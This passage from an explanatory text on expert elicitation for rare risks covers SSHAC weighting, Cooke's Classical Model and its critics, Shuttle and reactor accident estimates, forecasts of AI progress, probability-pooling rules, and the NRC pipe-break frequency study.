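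The integrator usually weights the evaluators equally. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues say in *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (1998) that equal weighting makes sense only if the experts are equally informed and credible, and either independent of one another or about equally dependent. Specialists in the same field are rarely independent, so the process is designed to make them share as much evidence as possible. But if all the evaluators learn the same mistake at the workshop, averaging their answers will not remove it.

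Equal weights can also give one eccentric expert too much influence. In an earlier study, one expert said that earthquakes of intensity XII, the highest level on the scale of observed damage, would certainly occur throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this view a weight of 20%. But if the panel agrees that only one specialist in a hundred would take it seriously, the integrator can give it a weight of 1%, because the panel is supposed to represent the wider community.

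Applied to the five invented models above, this rule gives a weight of 1% to the estimate of 100 in 100,000 and divides the rest among the other four. The mean falls from 22 to about 3.5 in 100,000. The eccentric model still contributes more than a quarter of that mean, so the choice between a weight of 1% and 2% matters more than most of the debate about the other models. The integrator has to make such choices with little evidence about what a hundred specialists would think.

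Peer reviewers are the main check on the integrator. They can read the final report, or they can follow the project from the start and object while there is still time to change it. The committee strongly recommended the second approach for complex questions, though it acknowledged that reviewers lose some independence when they help shape the work. A National Research Council review panel thought the committee's most important message was the value of choosing experts wisely and guiding their discussions skilfully, both of which are hard to write into a rule.

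### Later practice

In one of the first full applications, in 1995 and 1996, ten earth scientists estimated the annual chance that molten rock would cut through a planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. Their combined mean was 1.5 in 100 million, with a 90% range from about 0.05 to 5 in 100 million. US rules let the designers ignore events with a probability below 1 in 100 million a year. The range included that limit, but the mean was above it, so the designers had to analyse a volcanic eruption. Using the median or slightly different weights might have led to another decision.

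In 2012 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published NUREG-2117, practical guidance on Levels 3 and 4 that drew on experience with such projects. It changed the aim from representing the views of the informed community to representing the range of "technically defensible interpretations". This made it clearer that integrators should judge models by the evidence for them, not by how many experts support them. NUREG-2117 also treated Levels 3 and 4 as giving regulators comparable assurance. Large American studies have since mostly used Level 3, which needs no panel of separate evaluators. The current guidance, NUREG-2213, was published in 2018.

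Large studies still take years and cost millions of dollars. A Level 3 study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States began in 2008, and its sponsors released the results in early 2012. The team used records of earthquakes from 1568 to 2008. Power Magazine reported that the new model was expected to estimate a higher probability for a given level of shaking than older models did. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the NRC asked plants to use the new model to reassess their earthquake hazards, according to PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants*.

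### Stable answers and correct answers

The committee wanted results to stay stable for five to ten years unless important new evidence appeared. Earlier estimates had not always lasted. In the 1990s the NRC calculated that the typical annual chance of shaking beyond the design level at 29 eastern plants was 1 in 100,000. By the mid-2000s, newer work had raised the figure to about 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because of new ground-motion models (NRC's *Issue 199* gives the background). No procedure could have included models that did not yet exist, and a logic tree gives zero weight to any model left out, so its range covers only the ideas that experts had at the time.

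A stable estimate can also be inaccurate, and shaking strong enough to test these estimates may not occur at a given plant for thousands of years. Analysts can at least measure how much a result depends on the choice of experts. *Precision of Seismic Hazard Evaluations in Central and Eastern North America* (McGuire, 2012) used the bootstrap, which recalculates a result from random samples of the original data. With the five invented models at equal weights, an analyst could draw five experts at random many times, allowing repeats within each draw, and calculate the mean each time. About a third of the draws would leave out the fifth expert and give a mean of 4 in 100,000 or less, while the rest would give a mean above 20 in 100,000.

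In a SSHAC study, a reader of the logic tree can see how much of the estimated hazard comes from a minority model, what weight the integrator gave that model and why, and how the answer would change if the model were proved right or wrong. This is especially useful when many plants rely on the same models. If the most pessimistic ground-motion model is correct, the risk is higher at all 69 plants at once, so accidents at different plants can't be treated as independent.

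The process works as well as it does partly because seismologists share basic assumptions and data. Nearly all of them accept the Gutenberg–Richter relationship, though they may disagree about the values of a and b. They also use the same catalogues of past earthquakes, and moderate earthquakes regularly give them new recordings to compare with their models. An integrator can therefore represent most disagreements as branches of a single tree. If experts disagreed about the steps towards a disaster, or had no observations of smaller events to test their models against, the integrator would have to invent much of the tree as well as its weights.

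## Testing experts on known answers and on what later happened

The integrator in a SSHAC study has to decide how much weight each view deserves, often with little evidence about whose judgment is better. In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, the analyst gets this evidence by also asking the experts roughly ten seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Experts who do well on these get more weight on the study's main questions. For example, the analyst might ask the dam engineers how fast water was seeping through a certain embankment on the day an inspector measured it.

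Seed questions have to come from the experts' own field. In an early study, Cooke and two colleagues found that experts' performance on almanac questions did not predict their performance on professional ones.

### The calibration score

For each seed question, the expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she is well calibrated, the truth should fall into these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and the shares observed over N seed questions s₁ to s₄. The relative entropy measures how far apart they are:

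I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

The quantity I is zero when the shares match exactly, and an empty interval adds nothing to it. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2N × I roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value from that distribution, the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck, so a higher score is better.

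Suppose an engineer answers ten seed questions. The truth falls below her 5% quantile twice, above her 95% quantile twice, and into each of the middle intervals three times. Then

I = 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) = 0.555 − 0.243, or about 0.311

and 2N × I is 20 × 0.311, or 6.2, which gives a score of about 0.10. Other patterns of ten answers give very different scores:

| Below 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% | 2N × I | Calibration score |
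|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 16.0 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

The engineer in the last row said she was 90% certain of her ranges, but they missed the true value eight times out of ten. The expert in the row above gave ranges that always contained the true value, but she still scores badly because her medians were always too low.

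Ten seed questions are too few to catch every overconfident expert. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, considers an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. With ten seed questions, this expert has a 54% chance of scoring below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, so nearly half of such experts would pass. The same expert has a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated one, which rises to 24% with only five seed questions.

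### From scores to weights

An expert could avoid most misses by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that covers the true answer and all the experts' quantiles, and extends it by 10% at each end. The information score is the relative entropy between the expert's distribution and a flat distribution over that interval, averaged over the questions. For some quantities, the analyst uses a logarithmic scale. If the extended interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who gives quantiles of 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

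An expert's weight is the product of the two scores if the calibration score reaches a cut-off, and zero if it doesn't. The analyst rescales the weights to add up to one and takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions. Here are three invented engineers:

| Engineer | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight without a cut-off | Weight with a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
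| A | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 89% | 100% |
| B | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.023 | 11% | 0 |
| C | 0.000005 | 1.15 | 0.000006 | 0.003% | 0 |

Engineer C gives the most informative answers but gets almost no weight, because calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of ten.

The model needs a cut-off because without one, experts could sometimes expect a higher long-run score by misstating their beliefs. The theory doesn't specify the cut-off's value, so the analyst tries different ones and keeps the one that gives the combined answer the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions.

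This can give one expert all the weight. The *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* describes a study of what would happen if Asian carp established themselves in Lake Erie. Eleven fisheries specialists answered up to 15 seed questions, mostly about the lake's existing fish, and their calibration scores ran from 0.000002 to 0.76. Nine of them scored above 0.05. Two of those nine had a slightly higher product of calibration and information than the specialist who scored 0.76, but the best cut-off excluded everyone except that specialist. The panel's combined answer was therefore that specialist's alone, although several others had done nearly as well on the test.

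### Do the weights help on new questions?

Weights chosen to fit the seed questions will look good on those same questions. A better test would use the questions the experts were hired to answer, but their answers seldom become known in time. Researchers instead split the seed questions, calculate the weights from one part and test them on the rest.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, cross-validated expert weights in 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. For each study, they calculated weights from every possible selection of 80% of the seed questions and compared the weighted answer with one that counted all the experts equally. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies.

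| Test | Studies | Performance weights did better | Average ratio of scores, performance to equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 26 | 1.44 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 42 | 1.63 |

The score here is again the product of calibration and information, and the average is a geometric mean. If the two kinds of weights were equally good, performance weights would win 26 or more of 33 comparisons only about one time in a thousand. Colson and Cooke also combined their 33 studies with 40 older ones, using splits of every size, and performance weights won in 54 of the 73. When the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them, the average ratio for the 33 studies was 3.36, so most of the apparent advantage disappeared on new questions.

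The remaining advantage of performance weights came from narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, their average calibration score on new questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. They made up for this by being more informative. In the 33 studies, they roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to about halving the width of a 90% range. The narrower ranges are worth the lower calibration for someone who wants a usable forecast, but less so for a regulator who mainly worries about the far end of the range, because narrowing a range can remove outcomes the regulator needs to consider.

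Performance weights also bring the median somewhat closer to the truth. Cooke and colleagues found that the usual way of getting a single best estimate, averaging the experts' medians, had 1.46 times the error of taking the median of an equally weighted combination of their full distributions. It had 1.65 times the error of taking the median of a performance-weighted combination. Most of the improvement therefore comes from combining full distributions, and the weights reduce the error by about another 12%.

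All this assumes that some experts are better than others at judging uncertainty. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies had calibration scores below 0.05, but some of the differences between experts could be luck. To check, Cooke and colleagues created artificial experts with no lasting skill by shuffling the answers to each question among a panel's members, 1,000 times for every study. If the differences were luck, a real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The researchers estimate that luck alone might explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

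### Clemen's objections and later ones

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the scheme rewards experts for reporting their beliefs honestly on each question. It may not, because the calibration score depends only on how many answers fall into each interval. A dam engineer who knew nothing about seepage could set her quantiles far too high or low to put each true answer in the interval she wanted, and so produce the pattern that scores 0.83.

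Scoring each question separately with a proper scoring rule would close this loophole. Cooke (2008) objected in *Response to discussants* that such rules can favour a badly calibrated forecaster. He imagined two people who each forecast the chance of rain for 1,000 days, giving 5% on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. One is perfectly calibrated. For the other, it never rains on days with a forecast below 50% and always rains on the rest. The quadratic score, a relative of the Brier score, gives the badly calibrated forecaster the better score, 0.835 against 0.665.

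For deciding whether to carry an umbrella, the quadratic score ranks the forecasters correctly, since the badly calibrated one separates wet days from dry ones perfectly. Cooke's example is more persuasive for rare catastrophes, because a regulator who compares the cost of a stronger dam with the chance that the old one will burst needs the probability itself to be accurate.

Clemen also tested whether the weights work on new data. He removed one seed question at a time from each of 14 studies, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine studies. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good 21% of the time.

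Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight, and their average forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the 80% expert gets four times the weight of the other, and the weighted forecast for tails falls to 32%. If the analyst removes one of the heads instead, the forecast for heads falls to 32%. The weighted forecast therefore looks poor on every toss, because removing a result shifts weight towards the expert who thought that result less likely.

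Cooke took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions, split the questions in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons, which would happen by chance about one time in 800. But other researchers who removed one question at a time had mixed results. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies in 2008 and no significant difference across 40 studies a year later. Colson and Cooke say some of the values in that work differ greatly from those in the original studies.

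The dispute resumed in 2015, when Bolger and Rowe (2015) argued in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that unequal weights were unlikely to bring significant benefits, because it is so hard to construct a reliable and valid measure of expertise. Cooke (2015) replied under the same title that their evaluation had made no use of the large public record of expert performance. In their rejoinder, *There is Data, and then there is Data*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) held that only experimental evidence could settle the matter.

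A test on geopolitical forecasts gave Cooke slight support. Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, used data from a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, in which groups of about ten people followed the IDEA protocol. In the one year with enough data, performance weights slightly improved the best group's accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant. The organisers had filled that group with the previous year's best forecasters, so its members may have differed too little for weights to matter much.

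Even if the method works on average, the weights in a single study can be unstable. Cooke and colleagues describe a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. There are 560 ways to leave out three of the questions. Eight of the experts received some weight in at least one of these cases, and for seven of the eight, the share ranged from none of the weight to all of it depending on which three questions were left out. Analysts should therefore also report the equally weighted answer and, if the two answers differ greatly, check whether they still do after a few seed questions are removed.

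### From ten-year floods to thousand-year floods

In July 2021 a flood on the river Meuse produced the highest flow ever measured at Borgharen, near the Dutch border with Belgium. The model that sets design conditions for the Dutch part of the river had generated 50,000 years of summer flows, and none exceeded it. In *Using the classical model for structured expert judgment to estimate extremes*, Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok (2024) tried to describe the uncertainty about such floods better.

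In one study, seven experts estimated two flows for each of a river's main tributaries: the flow exceeded on average once in ten years and the flow exceeded on average once in 1,000 years. Gauges had recorded enough floods to establish the ten-year flows, so these served as seed questions. Instead of weighting the experts equally, the Classical Model gave most of the weight to the two who did best on the ten-year flows, and this narrowed the uncertainty in the combined answer. The most plausible results came from combining the experts' estimates with the measurements, which alone gave little information about the extremes.

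These seed questions are about as close to the real question as an analyst could hope for, since they concern the same rivers and the same quantity. But the study's results still depend on the assumption that skill at estimating ten-year floods carries over to floods a hundred times rarer. Rongen and colleagues point out that a river may respond differently to extreme rain than to ordinary storms, so statisticians can't simply extrapolate from ordinary floods. Experts' experience of ordinary floods could mislead them for the same reason.

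The Classical Model could not detect the problem, because it tests only the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Suppose two experts give the same three quantiles for the damage from a flood, with a median of €1 million and a 95% quantile of €10 million. They will get the same scores on this question whatever the true damage is. But one thinks the damage is log-normal, which implies a 1 in 10,000 chance that it exceeds about €180 million. The other thinks that above €10 million it follows a power law, in which an amount ten times as large is a tenth as likely to be exceeded. This implies a 1 in 10,000 chance that the damage exceeds €5 billion. The experts differ by a factor of 27 on the extreme damage that matters most, and no number of ordinary seed questions would show who is right.

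Asking for more extreme quantiles would not help much. Suppose an expert gives values that she says have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being too low, when the real chance is 1 in 100. She would still have a 90% chance of answering ten seed questions without a miss. Good performance at the 5% and 95% quantiles is a reason to trust an expert's ordinary ranges, but it does not show that the expert can judge events with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

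### The Space Shuttle

Sometimes enough time passes to compare an estimate for a rare disaster with what happened. The physicist Richard Feynman was on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one.

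The Shuttles flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two of them, *Challenger* and *Columbia*. That is 1 flight in 67.

| Estimated risk per flight | Chance of a loss in the first 25 flights | Chance of at least two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 22% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 1 in 4,000 | About 1 in a million |

*Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, so even that short record was strong evidence against the managers' estimate. A few dozen trials can settle a disagreement between estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000, but not finer disagreements. Two losses in 135 flights are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any constant risk per flight from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19.

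Neither estimate came from a structured elicitation, and Feynman collected his figures after the *Challenger* accident, when hindsight may have made the engineers more pessimistic. Even so, the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts retrospectively estimated the risk of the first flights at about 1 in 10.

### Reactor accidents

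WASH-1400 estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States, so if the estimate applied everywhere, one core melt would be the expected number. The observed number depends on what one counts:

| What to count | Core melts | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate were 1 in 20,000 |
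|---|---|---|---|
| American reactors only | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Reactors worldwide | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Reactors worldwide, with three smaller melts | 8 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.001% |

The three accidents are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so the total is five reactors. The last row adds Fermi 1 near Detroit, where some fuel melted in 1966, and two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France, where a small part of the fuel melted in 1969 and 1980.

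A defender of WASH-1400 can argue that only Three Mile Island counts, because the study covered American water-cooled reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. A single melt is then not very surprising. A critic can answer that Fukushima should count three times, because the estimate was for each reactor. But the percentages in the table are calculated as if melts were independent, and one tsunami disabled all three reactors, so the 0.4% overstates the evidence against the estimate. The last row does too, and it also includes unusual designs and much smaller accidents. But a defender can't exclude those accidents merely because the melting was partial, since the melting at Three Mile Island was partial too.

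If the estimate were correct, the accident record would be anywhere from mildly unlucky to nearly impossible, depending on how accidents are counted. The four observed rates vary much less. They are all between three and eight times the estimate, and all but the highest lie within the factor of 5 that WASH-1400 gave as its uncertainty. WASH-1400 seems to have underestimated the risk, but by far less than the Shuttle managers, whose estimate was about 1,500 times lower than the observed rate. Past rates may overstate the risk at plants operating today, because regulators required changes after each of the three major accidents.

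### Forecasts of AI progress

The first results of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provide a similar comparison for AI. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes how the 169 specialists and superforecasters did. Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened:

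| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists gave higher probabilities to all four outcomes. Multiplying the probabilities in each column, as if the questions were independent, gives the specialists an advantage of about 65 to 1. But all four outcomes depended largely on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. On any single question, the advantage was between two and four to one.

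Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, which made the rules hard to beat. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

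The same forecasters who underestimated progress in AI were too optimistic about climate technology. The specialists' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 and 0.32 million. Raising every forecast of technical progress because of the AI results would have made these forecasts worse.

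The resolved questions could in principle serve as seed questions for the tournament's estimates of catastrophe by 2100. If the most accurate forecasters had tended to give high or low estimates, that would be a reason to move the group's answer toward theirs. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting participants by their record so far would therefore do little to settle their disagreement about AI.

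The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

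## Combining answers that differ by orders of magnitude

Five experts estimate the chance of a certain disaster this decade at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. They have all read the same dossier, heard one another's reasons and answered again in private. Their scores on seed questions give the analyst no reason to trust one expert more than another. If she has to report a single number, it will be about 0.1% or about 2.2%, depending on how she averages the estimates.

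### The formulas

The experts' probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, and their weights, w₁ to wₙ, add up to one. Here every weight is 1/5.

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean:

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

For the five experts this is 0.11111 / 5, or 2.2%. The expert who said 1 in 10 contributes nine tenths of it.

The logarithmic pool starts from the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities that the disaster happens, G, and of the probabilities that it does not, H:

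G = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × pₙ^wₙ

H = (1 − p₁)^w₁ × (1 − p₂)^w₂ × … × (1 − pₙ)^wₙ

Here G is 0.1% and H is 97.7%. They don't add up to 100%, so the analyst rescales them to get an answer of G / (G + H), or 0.102%.

The geometric mean of odds converts each probability to odds, p / (1 − p), and takes their weighted geometric mean. The result is G / H, which converts back to the same 0.102%. The two methods are therefore identical for a yes-or-no question. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that both are most naturally seen as an ordinary average of the logarithms of the odds.

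The median is the middle answer, 0.1%.

The choice matters much less for ordinary probabilities. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) gives the example of a meteorologist advising the governor of Florida on hurricane preparations, whose three models give probabilities of 10%, 25% and 70%. The median is 25%, the logarithmic pool 31% and the arithmetic mean 35%, and few governors would act differently on 31% than on 35%.

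Changing one expert's answer at a time shows what each average depends on:

| Change | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| Highest answer rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5 | 4.2% | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| Middle answer rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 | 2.3% | 0.14% | 0.5% |
| Lowest answer falls to 1 in a billion | 2.2% | 0.016% | 0.1% |
| Lowest answer falls to zero | 2.2% | 0 | 0.1% |

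The logarithmic pool is insensitive to one very high answer but sensitive to one very low one, despite its reputation for resisting outliers. If a single expert says "impossible", the pooled probability is zero whatever the others answer. The median of five answers is immune to both kinds of outlier, but it doesn't reflect how far away the other four answers are.

### What each average assumes about the disagreement

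Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when each rule gives the correct probability. The linear pool is correct when the experts' answers describe alternative cases and only one case applies. For example, the five experts might each hold a different theory of how the disaster works, each with a one in five chance of being true. The logarithmic pool is correct when the sources are repeating the same evidence. It also makes sense when the experts are all estimating the same true value, with errors that are random on a logarithmic scale.

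Suppose that 1,000 unrelated hazards each have a panel with these five answers. If one expert, chosen at random for each hazard, is right, about 22 of the disasters will happen, as the linear pool predicts. If the true chance is always 0.1% and the experts scatter around it, about one will happen, as the logarithmic pool predicts. The answers fit both cases, so the analyst has to look at the experts' reasons. If an expert made a slip in converting units, the analyst can treat it as an error to average away. But if the expert has a theory that the other four cannot refute, and it has a 1 in 5 chance of being right and implies a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, then the probability of disaster is at least 2%, however low the other estimates are.

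This is the main argument for the arithmetic mean. An analyst who thinks a one-in-five weight is too high for an extreme view can lower it, as a SSHAC integrator would, but should not expect this to bring the mean down to 0.1%. Even removing the expert with the highest estimate leaves a mean of 0.28%, nine tenths of which comes from the expert who said 1 in 100.

The logarithmic pool has one technical advantage. Suppose everyone learns a fact that is twice as likely to be observed if the disaster is coming. The logarithmic pool gives the same result whether the experts update before the analyst combines their answers or the analyst updates the combined answer. The linear pool gives 4.1% if the experts update first and 4.3% if the analyst updates the combined answer.

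Neither pool is right if the experts have answered different questions. Suppose each of the five estimated the probability of disaster by a different route. The probability that at least one route leads to disaster is 11% if the routes are independent. If the analyst doesn't know how the routes are related, it could be anywhere from 10%, the largest of the five estimates, to 11.1%, their sum. Averaging the estimates would give 2.2%, about a fifth of the correct probability.

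### Extremizing

If two experts have separate evidence for the same conclusion, the combined evidence is stronger than either's alone, but an average doesn't reflect this. Extremizing corrects for it by moving the average away from 50%, usually with the same γ formula that analysts use to correct one person's answers. For the five experts, γ = 1.5 turns 0.1% into about 1 in 30,000, and γ = 2 turns it into about 1 in 950,000.

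Good evidence supports extremizing on ordinary questions. Han and Budescu describe a geopolitical tournament with more than 2,000 forecasters, in which the best value of γ was usually above 1, though sometimes below it. Medians needed less extremizing than means. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) attributes the result to differences in what forecasters know. It proves that when those differ, slight extremizing is more likely to help than to harm, but also shows that extremizing doesn't always help.

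For rare events, extremizing should push the combined probability away from the experts' shared starting estimate, not from 50%. Suppose everyone would put a dam's chance of bursting at 1 in 10,000 before inspecting it. Two engineers then find independent signs of trouble, and each raises the chance to 1 in 1,000. Each sign multiplies the odds by ten, so together they justify about 1 in 100. Extremizing away from 50% with γ = 2 gives 1 in a million, which is 10,000 times too low and below even the starting estimate. If both engineers had found the same sign, the answer should have stayed at 1 in 1,000.

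The correct formula for two experts with independent evidence includes the starting probability, π. Tammet and colleagues give it as

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π

where o₁ and o₂ are the experts' odds. With five experts, the last factor appears four times. The five answers then give wildly different results:

| Probability before anyone's evidence | Combined probability if all five have independent evidence |
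|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92% |

If the experts started from a probability of 1 in 100, most of them have found reassuring evidence, but if they started from 1 in 10,000, three of them have found alarming evidence. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) builds the starting probability into its method for this reason. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) proves that extremizing can beat plain averaging for forecasts of quantities, and finds that knowing the starting point changes how much an analyst can achieve.

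Experts on a rare hazard usually don't have independent evidence, especially after an IDEA or SSHAC workshop. Extremizing would count much of their shared evidence several times, so analysts should probably avoid it.

### The pipe-break study

US rules require a nuclear plant's emergency cooling to cope with the sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the reactor's cooling system. Engineers consider such a break extremely unlikely, and preparing for it uses resources that could reduce more likely risks. In the early 2000s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered relaxing the requirement for breaks above a certain size. To choose that size, it needed to know how often breaks of each size occur, but only the smallest had ever happened. It therefore ran an expert elicitation and published the results in 2008 as NUREG-1829, *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies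 Through the Elicitation Process*.

NRC staff first tried the exercise on a panel of colleagues. They then recruited 12 specialists from reactor companies, consultancies, US national laboratories and safety organisations in Sweden and Germany. At the first meeting, the panel broke the problem into parts, practised on questions about chronic disease statistics, and defined base cases, which were fully specified situations such as cracking in one type of pipe under stated conditions. A few members calculated how often each base case would lead to a break, some from operating records and others from models of how cracks grow.

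Panellists answered the questionnaire with ratios to these base cases, each with a 90% range and reasons. For example, a panellist might judge a certain pipe 3 times as likely to break as the base case, with a range from 0.5 to 20 times. Each panellist chose which base-case calculation to start from and answered only the questions within their expertise. After a day-long interview, they refined their answers at home, then saw the preliminary results and everyone's reasons at a final meeting, where they could change their answers again.

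The analysts added up each panellist's answers to get one total for boiling-water reactors, which make steam in the reactor itself, and another for pressurized-water reactors, which make it in a separate circuit. They combined the panellists' totals only at the end, because the panellists had divided the plant's components differently.

The analysts also adjusted for experts' usual overconfidence by widening the narrower ranges. For each panellist, they calculated the ratio of the 95% quantile to the median. They raised any ratio below the panel's geometric mean to that mean and left the rest unchanged, then did the same for the lower limits. They decided against treating every 90% range as a 50% range, which would have stretched an upper limit of 5 times the median to about 51 times, because they judged the resulting increases unsupportable.

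### Results under each average

NRC calculated the group's answer in several ways. The main results use the geometric mean of the panellists' answers, taken separately for each quantile and for the mean. A second version uses the arithmetic mean in the same way. A third averages the panellists' whole distributions, which is like picking a panellist at random and then drawing a value from that person's distribution. For breaks at least 7 inches across in boiling-water reactors, the number of breaks expected in a million years of operation at one plant was:

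| Method | 5% quantile | Median | Mean | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of answers | 0.086 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 29 |
| Arithmetic mean of answers | 1.6 | 52 | 260 | 1,000 |
| Average of whole distributions | 0.032 | 1.4 | 260 | 650 |

The overconfidence adjustment raised the first of these means by roughly 15%. Switching from the geometric to the arithmetic mean raised it 36-fold.

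Most of the gap came from one person, called panellist C in the report. The others expected large breaks to be much rarer than small ones. C thought that corrosion could crack the large recirculation pipes and that a weakened pipe would go straight to a large break, so C's estimated frequency hardly fell as break size increased. At 7 inches, C's estimate was about a hundred times the others'.

The mean frequencies per million years show a smaller gap for most other sizes. Averaging the experts' whole distributions gives the same means as the arithmetic mean of their individual means.

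| Size of break (boiling-water / pressurized-water) | Boiling-water, geometric | Boiling-water, arithmetic | Pressurized-water, geometric | Pressurized-water, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ inch / ½ inch | 650 | 1,400 | 7,300 | 10,000 |
| 1⅞ / 1⅝ inches | 130 | 410 | 640 | 3,000 |
| 3¼ / 3 inches | 29 | 340 | 16 | 73 |
| 7 / 7 inches | 7.3 | 260 | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| 18 / 14 inches | 1.5 | 5.5 | 0.20 | 2.4 |
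| 41 / 31 inches | 0.0063 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 1.5 |

Only the first row can be compared with operating records, which gave about 550 breaks per million years for boiling-water reactors and 3,600 for pressurized-water reactors. The geometric means are closer to these figures, but the two averages in that row differ by at most a factor of about two, so the comparison is weak evidence about which average is better for large breaks.

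### The argument over the average

The NRC was considering relaxing its rules for breaks larger than the size with a mean frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, or 10 per million. For a boiling-water reactor, interpolating between the sizes in the table on logarithmic scales puts that size at about 6 inches with the geometric mean and about 16 inches with the arithmetic mean. For a pressurized-water reactor, the sizes are about 3.6 and 6.8 inches. The choice of average would therefore have determined which pipes got the strictest protection.

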